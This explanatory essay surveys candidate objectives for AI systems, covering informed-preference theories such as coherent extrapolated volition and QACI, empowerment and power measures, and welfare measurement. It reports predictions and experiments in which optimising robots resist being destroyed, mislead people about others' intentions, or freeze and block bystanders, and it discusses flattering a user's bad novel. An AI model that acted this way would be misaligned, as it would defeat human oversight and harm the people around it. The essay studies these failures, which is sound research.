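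Lehner and Yeo explore this reaction with an illustrative model of a radiologist who uses AI to look for cancer. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The AI leads the radiologist to find 25 cancers she would otherwise have missed, and to miss 10 she would otherwise have found. On their scale, the AI raises the expected value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. But the model also includes the consequences for the clinic when a review finds that the AI caused a miss or helped to find a cancer. Missed cancers prompt reviews, so the clinic discovers 80 per cent of the misses that the AI caused and only 1 per cent of the cancers that it helped to find. With a heavy penalty for each discovered miss, the clinic's expected utility falls to 0.15, and it would do better for itself by leaving the AI off.

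The numbers are made up, but the difference in visibility is realistic and distorts any estimate of harm and benefit based on complaints or incident reports. This distortion is separate from harm aversion. A clinic may reasonably give extra weight to patients harmed by a change, but has no good reason to overlook those who benefit.

Other researchers limit this kind of harm in advance. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with tools that offer a human expert a set of likely answers. Such a tool can do harm, in the paper's sense, only in cases the expert would have got right alone. The method searches for settings that keep the average harm below a limit chosen by the user, and under certain assumptions it can estimate or bound that average from observational data. This suits classification, where the expert's unaided answer is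 either right or wrong, but advice about someone's life can't be scored that way.

A system may also have its own estimate of the harm it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a counterfactual harm gap, the utility an AI expects a person to lose because it chose one decision over a default. The paper proves that the AI's behaviour limits what this estimate could be, so outsiders can infer it approximately. The estimate reflects the AI's beliefs about its effects, which could be wrong.

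## What people would value if they were better informed

The informed value of a change depends on whether the people it affects would want it if they understood it. Someone could estimate perfectly what a system changed and still not know this. Philosophers developed this idea of value as an account of what is good for a person decades before anyone proposed it as an objective for AI.

### Full information and the ideal adviser

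In 1979 the moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing whether a desire is rational by asking if it would survive the person being confronted, vividly and repeatedly, with the relevant facts. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four might well lose the aversion if he were confronted with the facts about them in this way.

In 1986, Peter Railton treated the informed person as an adviser. He defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person, who made no errors of reasoning, would want him to want in his actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His adviser would want him to drink clear fluids. What the adviser wants for the actual person differs from what he wants for himself.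 For example, an adviser who already speaks fluent Portuguese doesn't need lessons, but he may want the beginner to take them.

### Can one adviser know every life?

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single point of view can contain all the information the theory needs. Knowing how good a life would be includes knowing what it is like to live it, and some experiences depend on not having had others. The orphan monk in the opening section has no conception of life as a cook, which affects what the monastery is like for him. An adviser who has spent ten years in restaurants can't experience it that way. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives would let him experience each one without knowing the others, but he would eventually have to remember them all to compare them. His reaction to remembering them all at once may be a poor guide to how good each life is.

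Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who could absorb so much information would have changed too much to speak for the original person. A shy woman and a bold one would react differently to the same vivid account of a political career, so the theorist must first decide which temperament the adviser has, a choice that information alone cannot determine. The adviser may also stop caring about what the person cares about. Sobel suggested that an adviser might see our ordinary lives much as we would see our own lives after severe brain damage, and might even prefer them to end.

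Defenders can point out that Railton's adviser recommends what the person should want in their actual position, so the adviser's own boredom with the monastery is irrelevant. This helps only if the adviser still cares about the person for the person's own sake. If the theory simply stipulates that he does, it comes close to assuming the account of a person's good that it was meant to supply.

It is more promising to ask for less information. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, not what it is like to be an astronaut. This works for most everyday choices, though less well for a choice between whole lives. For those, a defender could use several advisers who have each lived only some of the lives, and let them vote. But three advisers might rank the options like this:

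- monk, cook, gardener
- cook, gardener, monk
- gardener, monk, cook

Two of the three prefer monk to cook, two prefer cook to gardener, and two prefer gardener to monk. The problems of combining many people's interests can therefore arise within one person.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under improved conditions. The entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists John Harsanyi's and Railton's ideal-adviser theories among the idea's closest predecessors.

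In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B. For harder questions, the AI would take a detailed model of Fred's mind and extrapolate it in four ways:

- Fred knows more, including where the diamond is.
- He thinks faster. If he plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, the AI works out the simpler method he would prefer after another week's thought.
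- He is more the person he wishes he were. Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others, but really because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. The AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
- He has grown up further together with other people. The model includes their influence on one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

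The AI also has to distinguish good arguments from other things that change minds. Arbital gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks a human brain. The standard for a valid argument has to be one that people would endorse. Arbital also ties the result to the person's mind as it is now, so a pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right. This matters for systems that can alter people's actual preferences.

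Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when he would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred today. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument before agreeing, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

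In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement is not decided by majority vote. He gives no formula for weighing preferences. If we multiplied each group's share by the strength of its preference, using invented strengths of 8 for the minority and 1 for the majority, the minority would win by 0.8 to 0.6. Any such calculation needs a common scale for the strength of different people's preferences, much as a sum of welfare needs a common unit.

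The AI would need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open and waits. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky began to worry that the rules for weighing agreement would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt, so he stopped treating them as a fixed part of the starting design. The extrapolation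 is meant to find out what system humanity wants next, and that system might not use extrapolation.

This approach requires the AI to predict the moral judgements of billions of people in conditions none of them has experienced. Yudkowsky expects an AI that cannot predict human moral judgements to fail early and harmlessly. An AI that predicts today's judgements well and distant ones badly is more worrying. Developers can test short-distance predictions by giving people the missing fact and seeing what they choose. Training on simulated hindsight relies on predictions over a similarly short distance. Developers could test some medium-distance predictions by educating volunteers for months, although a different course of education might lead them to different judgements. Long-distance predictions would, by definition, baffle people today even if they were correct, so bafflement is not evidence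 of a mistake.

The result also depends on the starting point. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures of the same person would probably write different AIs. He wants programmers to have no more say than anyone else, but they still choose the procedure that determines which changes count as improvements.

### Indirect normativity

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, AI alignment researcher Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely enough for a machine. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would discover it. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

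Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the underlying idea as a utility function. U(w) is how good I would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI should choose the action a that makes the expected value of U(w) as large as possible. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises how Christiano turns this into a definition:

1. Make a mathematical model of one human brain.
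2. Specify an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries reflecting on what is good.
3. Define U as whatever utility function the person eventually produces.

U is well defined even if nobody runs this process. The post compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. An AI would have to estimate the result. It might be confident that almost anyone who thought for centuries would object to murdering everyone alive, long before it could predict that person's views on art or population size. But an AI could be very good at acquiring power and still be bad at reasoning about such an abstract definition.

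Researchers could compare the brain model's answers with the real person's over a day or a month. This could reveal errors in the model, but it would provide little evidence of its accuracy in the three-hundredth year, because no real person will ever complete the process and give answers to compare.

The result could also depend on details that look technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people reason badly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but our capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be one source of our empathy. The modeller's choice may affect the morality that comes out centuries later, as may the choice of person and how long the process runs. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, this one has no built-in step for comparing different people's conclusions, though the deliberator could decide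 to consult models of everyone else.

### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

A later variant replaces the centuries with short periods of ordinary work. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed one version, the question-answer counterfactual interval proposal (QACI), at Orthogonal, an alignment research group. A real person receives a large file of random data (the "question"), considers it for a fixed period such as a day, and sends back a file in reply (the "answer"). The AI's objective depends on what the person would have replied if the question file had contained something else.

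Leake and Persson express this mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. Their definition covers many possible accounts of physics and many pairs of programs. In each pair, one program separates a state of the world into the question file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. The definition also favours the moments closest to the expected time, so that an attacker can't capture it by creating another copy of the file later.

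The substituted file contains a request for a good way to score actions. The answer must be a formula that assigns each action available to the AI a number between 0 and 1. The formula can include further substituted questions, so the person can write notes for another version of the same day. A chain of 1,000 such days contains nearly three years of thought, although no version of the person lives through more than one of them. The AI combines the scores from different hypotheses about where the files are and takes an action it expects to score well. Leake and Persson had not settled how to combine the scores, but they considered a simple average and a bargaining rule intended to make threats less effective.

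*the qaci alignment plan table of contents* presents the proposal as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition or a long reflection, an extended period in which people work out what they value. The interval ends before the AI acts, so the AI cannot improve its score by changing the person afterwards.

To pursue this objective, the AI must predict what one person would write in reply to a text they never received. Researchers can partly test this by giving the same person new questions on other days and comparing the answers with the AI's predictions. This tests only a single day of the chain. Later days begin with notes that no real person has ever seen, and small errors can accumulate. If each day had a one in 1,000 chance of garbling the notes beyond repair, a chain of 1,000 days would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing somewhere. The AI could also predict people perfectly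 and still go wrong because the mathematics picked out the wrong file. Leake and Persson were concerned about this type of failure.

Each day in the chain is a familiar situation for a human being, which is an advantage over spending centuries in an artificial environment. But every day starts from the same person in the same state, so if they have a headache or a blind spot about animals, every other version of them has it too.

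### Hard truths and pleasant lives

Maximising informed value and maximising experienced welfare can require opposite actions, even when every prediction is correct. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his novel is good, and it isn't. If the assistant praises it, he will write happily for ten years, with his welfare at 7 on a ten-point scale where zero is neutral. If it tells him the truth, he will have one year at 4 and nine at 6. The totals are 70 and 58, so an assistant that maximises experienced welfare would praise the novel. If on reflection he would prefer to know, an assistant that maximises informed value would tell him the truth.

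Railton's distinction is useful here because a fully informed version of the novelist already knows that the book is bad and has no need to be told. The assistant has to work out what that informed version would want for the actual novelist, who doesn't know. An informed self would not always want the actual person to be told the truth. A woman at risk of an untreatable genetic disease might decide, after careful thought, that she would rather not learn her test result. In her case, informed value and experienced welfare may both favour not telling her.

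A hedonist can say that the novelist's preference doesn't show what is good for him. After reflection, the novelist might also want to give his savings to flood victims, which could be admirable and still leave him worse off. Anyone who uses informed value as a measure of welfare therefore has to exclude some informed preferences. Parfit's restriction to preferences about one's own life would exclude the wish to help flood victims but keep the wish to know about the novel.

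Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between hedonism and informed-value accounts with *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. A hedonist can object to the loss of liberty only if it makes people's experience worse, and these robots prevent the distress it would cause. On an informed-value account, the loss is bad if people would care about liberty on reflection, even if they feel calm without it.

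### Whether reflection converges

If nearly everyone would reach the same values after enough thought, it would matter much less which person the process started with, and many errors in the model would matter less too. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the true utility function to a bright beacon on the highest hill, visible to travellers who have stopped on lower ones. The post treats this as possible but too uncertain to stake the future on. If reflection can get stuck on a lower hill, the AI would be left with an objective that is only nearly right.

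Research on human flourishing offers limited support for the idea that better-informed people would converge in their values. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the ingredients of a good life vary with culture, personal development and circumstances, but that research finds some common elements. Surveys in several countries point to the importance of social connection and childhood experience, and to complicated trade-offs that depend on context. This evidence is about how people live and judge their lives now. Two people could agree that friendship matters and still disagree, however long they reflected, about whether to give up some of it for a great achievement.

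Laukkonen and colleagues propose an arrangement that can work without convergence. Some users could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others could authorise one to hold them to longer-term goals they have endorsed. The novelist could ask in advance for honest criticism. The arrangement suits personal assistants better than it suits collective decisions such as setting climate policy, where one outcome applies to everyone.

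It also resembles the rule Yudkowsky recommends between friends: extrapolate no further than the other person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to an AI powerful enough to grant any wish. If such an AI told Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky thought this would be morally little different from shooting him.

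## What people remain able to achieve

An objective based on attainable value scores how well people could reach many possible goals, whichever ones they actually have. A system needs to know less about people to pursue this objective than to estimate what they would want after long reflection, which requires predicting minds in conditions nobody has observed. For example, a system can unlock a door for someone without knowing where she is going.

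### Capabilities and the problem of listing them

The moral argument for such objectives comes from Sen's capability approach, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be, as well as what they actually do. In one of Sen's examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go hungry, but the one who is fasting could eat. A measure of nutrition doesn't capture this difference, and a measure of contentment may not either, because people in bad circumstances learn to want less.

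Someone then has to decide which capabilities count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Sen declined to fix a list and preferred to leave the choice to public debate. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, point out that such a list is hard to compile and that a machine would need a deep understanding of what each entry means. They prefer to work mostly from the structure of a situation, meaning the actions open to a person and where each one leads.

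### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, so a person's empowerment is the largest number of bits her choices could write into the future:

E = max I(A; S′) = max [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, I is the information that A and S′ carry about each other, and H is uncertainty in bits. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the difference is large when many different states could follow and each action has a predictable result.

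Suppose a woman is in one of two rooms, each with eight squares of floor, and has enough moves to reach any square. If the door between the rooms is open, she can choose among 16 squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the door is locked, she can choose among eight, so it is 3 bits. Locking the door reduces her empowerment by 1 bit whether or not she meant to go next door. Now suppose the door is open but a machine carries her to a random square whatever she does. The uncertainty about where she ends up is 4 bits whether or not we know her actions, so her empowerment, the difference between the two, is zero.

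Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including differences that matter to nobody. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven useless switches and three time steps. A robot can either let the human reach the goals or block them and connect the switches. With the switches connected, the human can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, the human can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore connect the switches and block the goals.

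### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Heitzig and Potham take people's goals into account without asking which one a person has. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which she is home by six. For each goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that she would attain it if she tried. The estimate depends on a model in which people act partly from habit and partly by choosing, with some errors, what looks best to them. They also expect the robot to take the worst action that it has not publicly ruled out. The robot can therefore raise its estimates by making binding commitments, for example by labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say.

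A person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, gives four goals with a probability of one half each, and is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

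If the robot simply added up W across people, it could make up for one person's complete loss of choice by giving others more. Heitzig and Potham instead convert each person's power into an effective number of options, X = 2^W, and reward the robot at each moment with

−( Σ 1/X )^η

where the sum now runs over people. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, so that her X falls to 1, the sum stays above 1 however many options the other person gets.

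This protection weakens as the population grows. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the sum falls to 1.4, so the robot's reward rises. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms and give the general condition. If the sum uses 1/X^ξ, no gain to k other people who have one bit each can outweigh the loss of someone's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, which makes the rule behave much like maximin.

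The robot adds up its rewards over time, discounting later ones. Setting η slightly above 1 makes it prefer power spread evenly over the years. The robot maximises this total only softly, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. In the experiment described below, the final setting makes the robot 32 times as likely to choose an action with an expected total of −1 as one with −2. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure, like a list of goods, almost certainly omits something that full maximisation could sacrifice.

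Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a human from the square she wanted to reach. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and never learned which one was hers. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that the method can produce a helpful sequence of actions without a reward for any particular goal, but the test covered only one person in one simple layout.

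Heitzig and Potham derive their other predictions mainly from mathematical analysis of toy models. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks her to confirm once before obeying. Confirming takes time but raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from about 0.89 to 0.96. Some predictions are less welcome. The robot will usually let people pause it, but it will probably stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for failures in the whole approach.

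### Preserving options as a restraint

A system can also pursue an ordinary task and be penalized for closing off options. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed such a penalty, called relative reachability. It compares how easily the system could reach each possible state from the present state and from a baseline state, and penalizes the average loss.

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes across the two rooms. The short one earns 1 point but permanently locks the door behind the robot, leaving it unable to reach eight of the 16 squares. The long one earns 0.9 points. If the penalty is the fraction of squares lost, the short route scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot takes the long one. The penalty deters changes that are hard to reverse, such as breaking a vase, but allows the robot to move a chair that it could put back.

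The stepwise version compares the present with the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing at that step. If the robot instead compared the present with the world when it started work, it would have a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as eating the last apple. The stepwise baseline has the same weakness as comparing an assistant with switching it off today, because both take any existing dependence on the system for granted.

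Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions in place of states. For each one, it compares how well the system could do after an action with how well it could do after inaction:

penalty = average of | Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing) |

Qᵢ is the total amount of auxiliary reward i that the system could expect to collect from then on. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the penalty applies when the system gains ability as well as when it loses it. A robot that picked up a master key it did not need would incur a penalty, so the method discourages it from acquiring power.

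As Heitzig and Potham noted in 2026, both methods measure what the system itself can still do. Suppose the robot has a key and locks the woman in one of the rooms. The robot can still reach all 16 squares, so relative reachability gives almost no penalty, although she can reach only half as many as before. Basing the penalty on what she can reach would correct this. But a penalty alone gives a system no reason to help. If she was locked in before the robot arrived, a robot that only avoided penalties would leave her there, while one that maximised her power would let her out.

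### Assistants trained to empower their users

Computing empowerment exactly is impractical in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actual actions carry about later states. A system can estimate this from observed behaviour because it doesn't have to search for the most informative way of acting. Assistants trained with this measure did better than those trained with earlier empowerment methods in grid worlds with obstacles, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

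Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of people's average reward. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their goals are spread uniformly over all states. Real people want some states, such as being with their families, far more often than others, so the theorem gives limited reassurance about actual users.

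Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. Typing text that is easy to predict gives a programmer little influence over the program, so the researchers trained the assistant to write that text and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. For each point in a set of existing programs, a language model found the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and the assistant learned to produce it. The method needed no ratings from users.

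In tests where another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. In a double-blind study, 18 people tried the new assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
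|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

These differences favour an assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer. But enjoyment and acceptance do not show that people became able to achieve more. A beginner may learn from writing the predictable parts, and an assistant that always writes them could leave her less able to work alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible remedy: make the system assume that it may at some point start acting at random, so that it has a reason to preserve skills people could use without it.

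An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in grid worlds of 25 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

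| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. When assistants trained on the inferred goal could freeze the bystander, they repeatedly did so as she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated her movements as noise. Freezing her offered less advantage under the empowerment calculation, which already assumed that she moved at random.

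Part of the measured harm depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant doesn't move the box. She counts as disempowered because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes free her by accident, but she is no worse off than she would be with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues tried including both people's empowerment in the assistant's objective, using 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the others, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

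### Whether options are welfare

More options can leave a person worse off. Heitzig and Potham address part of this problem by allowing for mistakes in how people choose. In their model, a robot that offers a menu should include about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. It gives the person the equivalent of 5.3 certain options, compared with 3.5 from a menu of five and 2.8 from a menu of 100.

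With 19 options, however, she gets what she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time, which might be acceptable for choosing lunch but alarming for choosing a medicine. Raising ζ to 10 would cut the best menu to about two options and increase her success rate to about 95 per cent. The formula still leaves out the time she spends choosing and any regret afterwards, both of which affect her welfare.

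The measure also gives every goal the same weight, whatever it is. Suppose a man can be sure of attaining any of ten goals, including visiting his children. If a robot makes that visit impossible but gives him two new television channels to watch, he has 11 goals and his power rises from 3.32 to 3.46 bits. The total also depends on how finely the designers divide the goals, since "eat lunch" could be one goal or fifty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention that an objective based on attaining goals can be gamed through the choice of goals. Designers who try to prevent this by selecting or weighting the goals that matter are again compiling a list of capabilities.

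Defenders can reply that options are easier to estimate than happiness. Others can have people try to get through a door or cancel a subscription and see whether they succeed. Researchers can also use records of what an agent did to estimate how much its actions influence outcomes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for AI agents that act through text. For deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often users attain the goals they pursue with how often they would satisfy a goal by chance. They intend this as a measurement, not a training signal.

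Options are also harder to fake than welfare in some ways. A person with an electrode in her pleasure centre may report perfect happiness, but if she no longer gets out of bed, she can attain fewer goals. Teaching someone to be content with poverty doesn't give them the means to travel. However, a robot scores options using its own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. The robot might then count options that people could never use.

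Some researchers go further and claim that well-being requires agency, the capacity to act effectively and influence one's own future. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system designed to satisfy people's intentions can also change those intentions. It may gradually narrow what people consider doing while they still feel in control. If designers treat agency as just another preference, the system can trade it away or teach people not to want it. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to evaluate agency separately from reward and to limit the loss of agency, even at some economic cost.

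One reason to protect people's agency is that someone who can still leave, refuse or change her mind can correct a system that has misjudged her welfare. This reason holds even if some welfare is possible without agency. The claim that all welfare requires agency is too strong, since a baby has very little agency and its life can still go well or badly. A hedonist would add that agency is good only for the experiences it brings, and Mitelut and colleagues allow that AI systems that chose people's goals for them might promote well-being better.

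This gives designers a reason to have the system aim at welfare while limiting how much it may reduce people's options. Heitzig and Potham consider a rule of this kind, under which a system pursues another objective but must not let people's long-term power fall below its starting level. They warn that sometimes no available action would satisfy the rule. In a flood, for example, every action available to a rescue system might leave people with fewer options than they had the day before, so its designers would need to say in advance which losses it may accept.

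## Measuring welfare

Anyone can check whether a woman is able to open a door, but only she can observe much of what makes her life go well or badly. Researchers have therefore mostly asked people how they feel, and economists have studied the answers for over fifty years.

A government that wants a rough idea of how its citizens are doing can tolerate an imperfect measure. A system that maximises the measure will tend to exploit the imperfections, so its developers need to know which of these properties the measure has:

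- Order: a higher score goes with higher welfare.
- Equal intervals: a rise from 3 to 4 is as large a gain as a rise from 7 to 8. A system needs this to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.
- Comparability: a 6 means the same for different people, and for the same person a year later.
- A meaningful zero: some score marks the point where a life is neither good nor bad for the person. This matters when the system's choices affect how long people live or how many people there are.
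- Validity that survives intervention: the score still tracks welfare once a system has started trying to raise it.

### Moments and days

Experience sampling comes closest to the continuous line that Edgeworth imagined. *Moment-to-Moment Transfer of Positive Emotions in Daily Life Predicts Future Course* describes a typical design. Participants wore a wristwatch that beeped at an unpredictable moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 07:30 and 22:30, for five or six days. After each beep they rated their mood on seven-point scales, and the researchers discarded any report made more than 15 minutes late. Because participants couldn't predict the beeps, the ratings were close to a random sample of waking moments. Their average, multiplied by the hours awake, estimates the integral of experienced welfare, provided the scale has equal intervals and a true zero. A drawback is that the design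 interrupts each person up to 60 times.

The day reconstruction method needs only one sitting. *As cold as a fish*, a study that used it, explains that people first write a private diary of the previous day, divided into episodes such as breakfast or the journey to work. They then rate how they felt during each one. Researchers can weight the ratings by the length of each episode. Suppose a man's positive feelings exceed his negative ones by 1 point during eight hours of work and by 4 points during two hours with friends, but his negative feelings exceed his positive ones by 1 point during an hour's commute. His total is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 point-hours over 11 hours, an average of about 1.4 points. In *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2008) call this duration-weighted difference net affect.

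Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, compared three ways of measuring mood in 90 Americans aged 50 or over. Within one week, each person answered phone prompts six times a day, filled in a diary every evening and reconstructed one day from memory. Average moods from the phone prompts and the diary correlated at 0.95 or more, and those from the reconstructed day correlated with both at 0.74 or more. For finer patterns, such as how long a mood lasts, the reconstructed day correlated with the other methods at only 0.03 to 0.41.

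An objective that adds up experience needs averages and durations, so the cheaper methods may be good enough for it. But these correlations would be just as high if everyone's diary overstated their happiness by ten points. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* cites a study by Dockray and colleagues that checked for this kind of bias in 94 working women. Their average happiness was the same in reconstructed days as in momentary ratings at almost every time of day.

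### Whole lives

Life-satisfaction questions measure welfare as people evaluate it themselves. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) gives a standard version: "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole". On the Cantril ladder, people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. In both cases, respondents decide what counts and how much. Lucas reports that researchers in this field usually object to fixed lists, partly because people weight the parts of life differently.

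The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, uses a list of goods, the five elements of flourishing that the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It has 23 questions, three on each element and the rest on negative emotion, health, loneliness and overall happiness. A developer who wants to know why someone's life is going badly will learn more from this profile than from a single number. But a developer who needs a single objective has to weight the five scores. If the weights are equal, an assistant that raises a user's accomplishment score by one point and lowers their relationships score by one point leaves the total unchanged.

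A well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person, for one year. A service that raises 200 people's satisfaction by half a point for a year produces 100 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being valued one WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices.

WELLBYs rely on every property that the life-satisfaction question may lack, most obviously a zero that marks a neutral life. A treatment that gives someone ten more years at a satisfaction of 7 produces 70 WELLBYs if a neutral life is at 0, but only 50 if it is at 2. In the first case the treatment is better than a counselling service worth 60 WELLBYs, and in the second it is worse. Answers to the survey question don't establish which score is neutral, because someone may be completely dissatisfied with a life that is still worth living.

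### Bodies and behaviour

Heart rate, skin conductance and the stress hormone cortisol change with people's feelings, and a wristband can record the first two without interrupting anyone. But these measures mainly indicate how aroused a person is, and both fear and delight can raise a pulse. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, add that physiology can't validate what people report, because to conclude that happiness is visible in the brain or bloodstream, researchers must first assume that people's reports of happiness were meaningful.

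Some behaviour gives a more independent check because it requires people to give something up, as leaving a job or a partner usually does. Staying in a job or continuing to use an app is weaker evidence of satisfaction, because a miserable worker may lack the savings to quit and a heavy user may be hooked.

### Which instrument has which property

The evidence for well-being ratings is strongest on order, meaning who is better off than whom. According to Lucas, low life satisfaction appears to predict suicidal behaviour. A meta-analysis he cites found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own well-being and ratings by people who know them. The correlation is modest, although friends and relatives see only part of a person's life.

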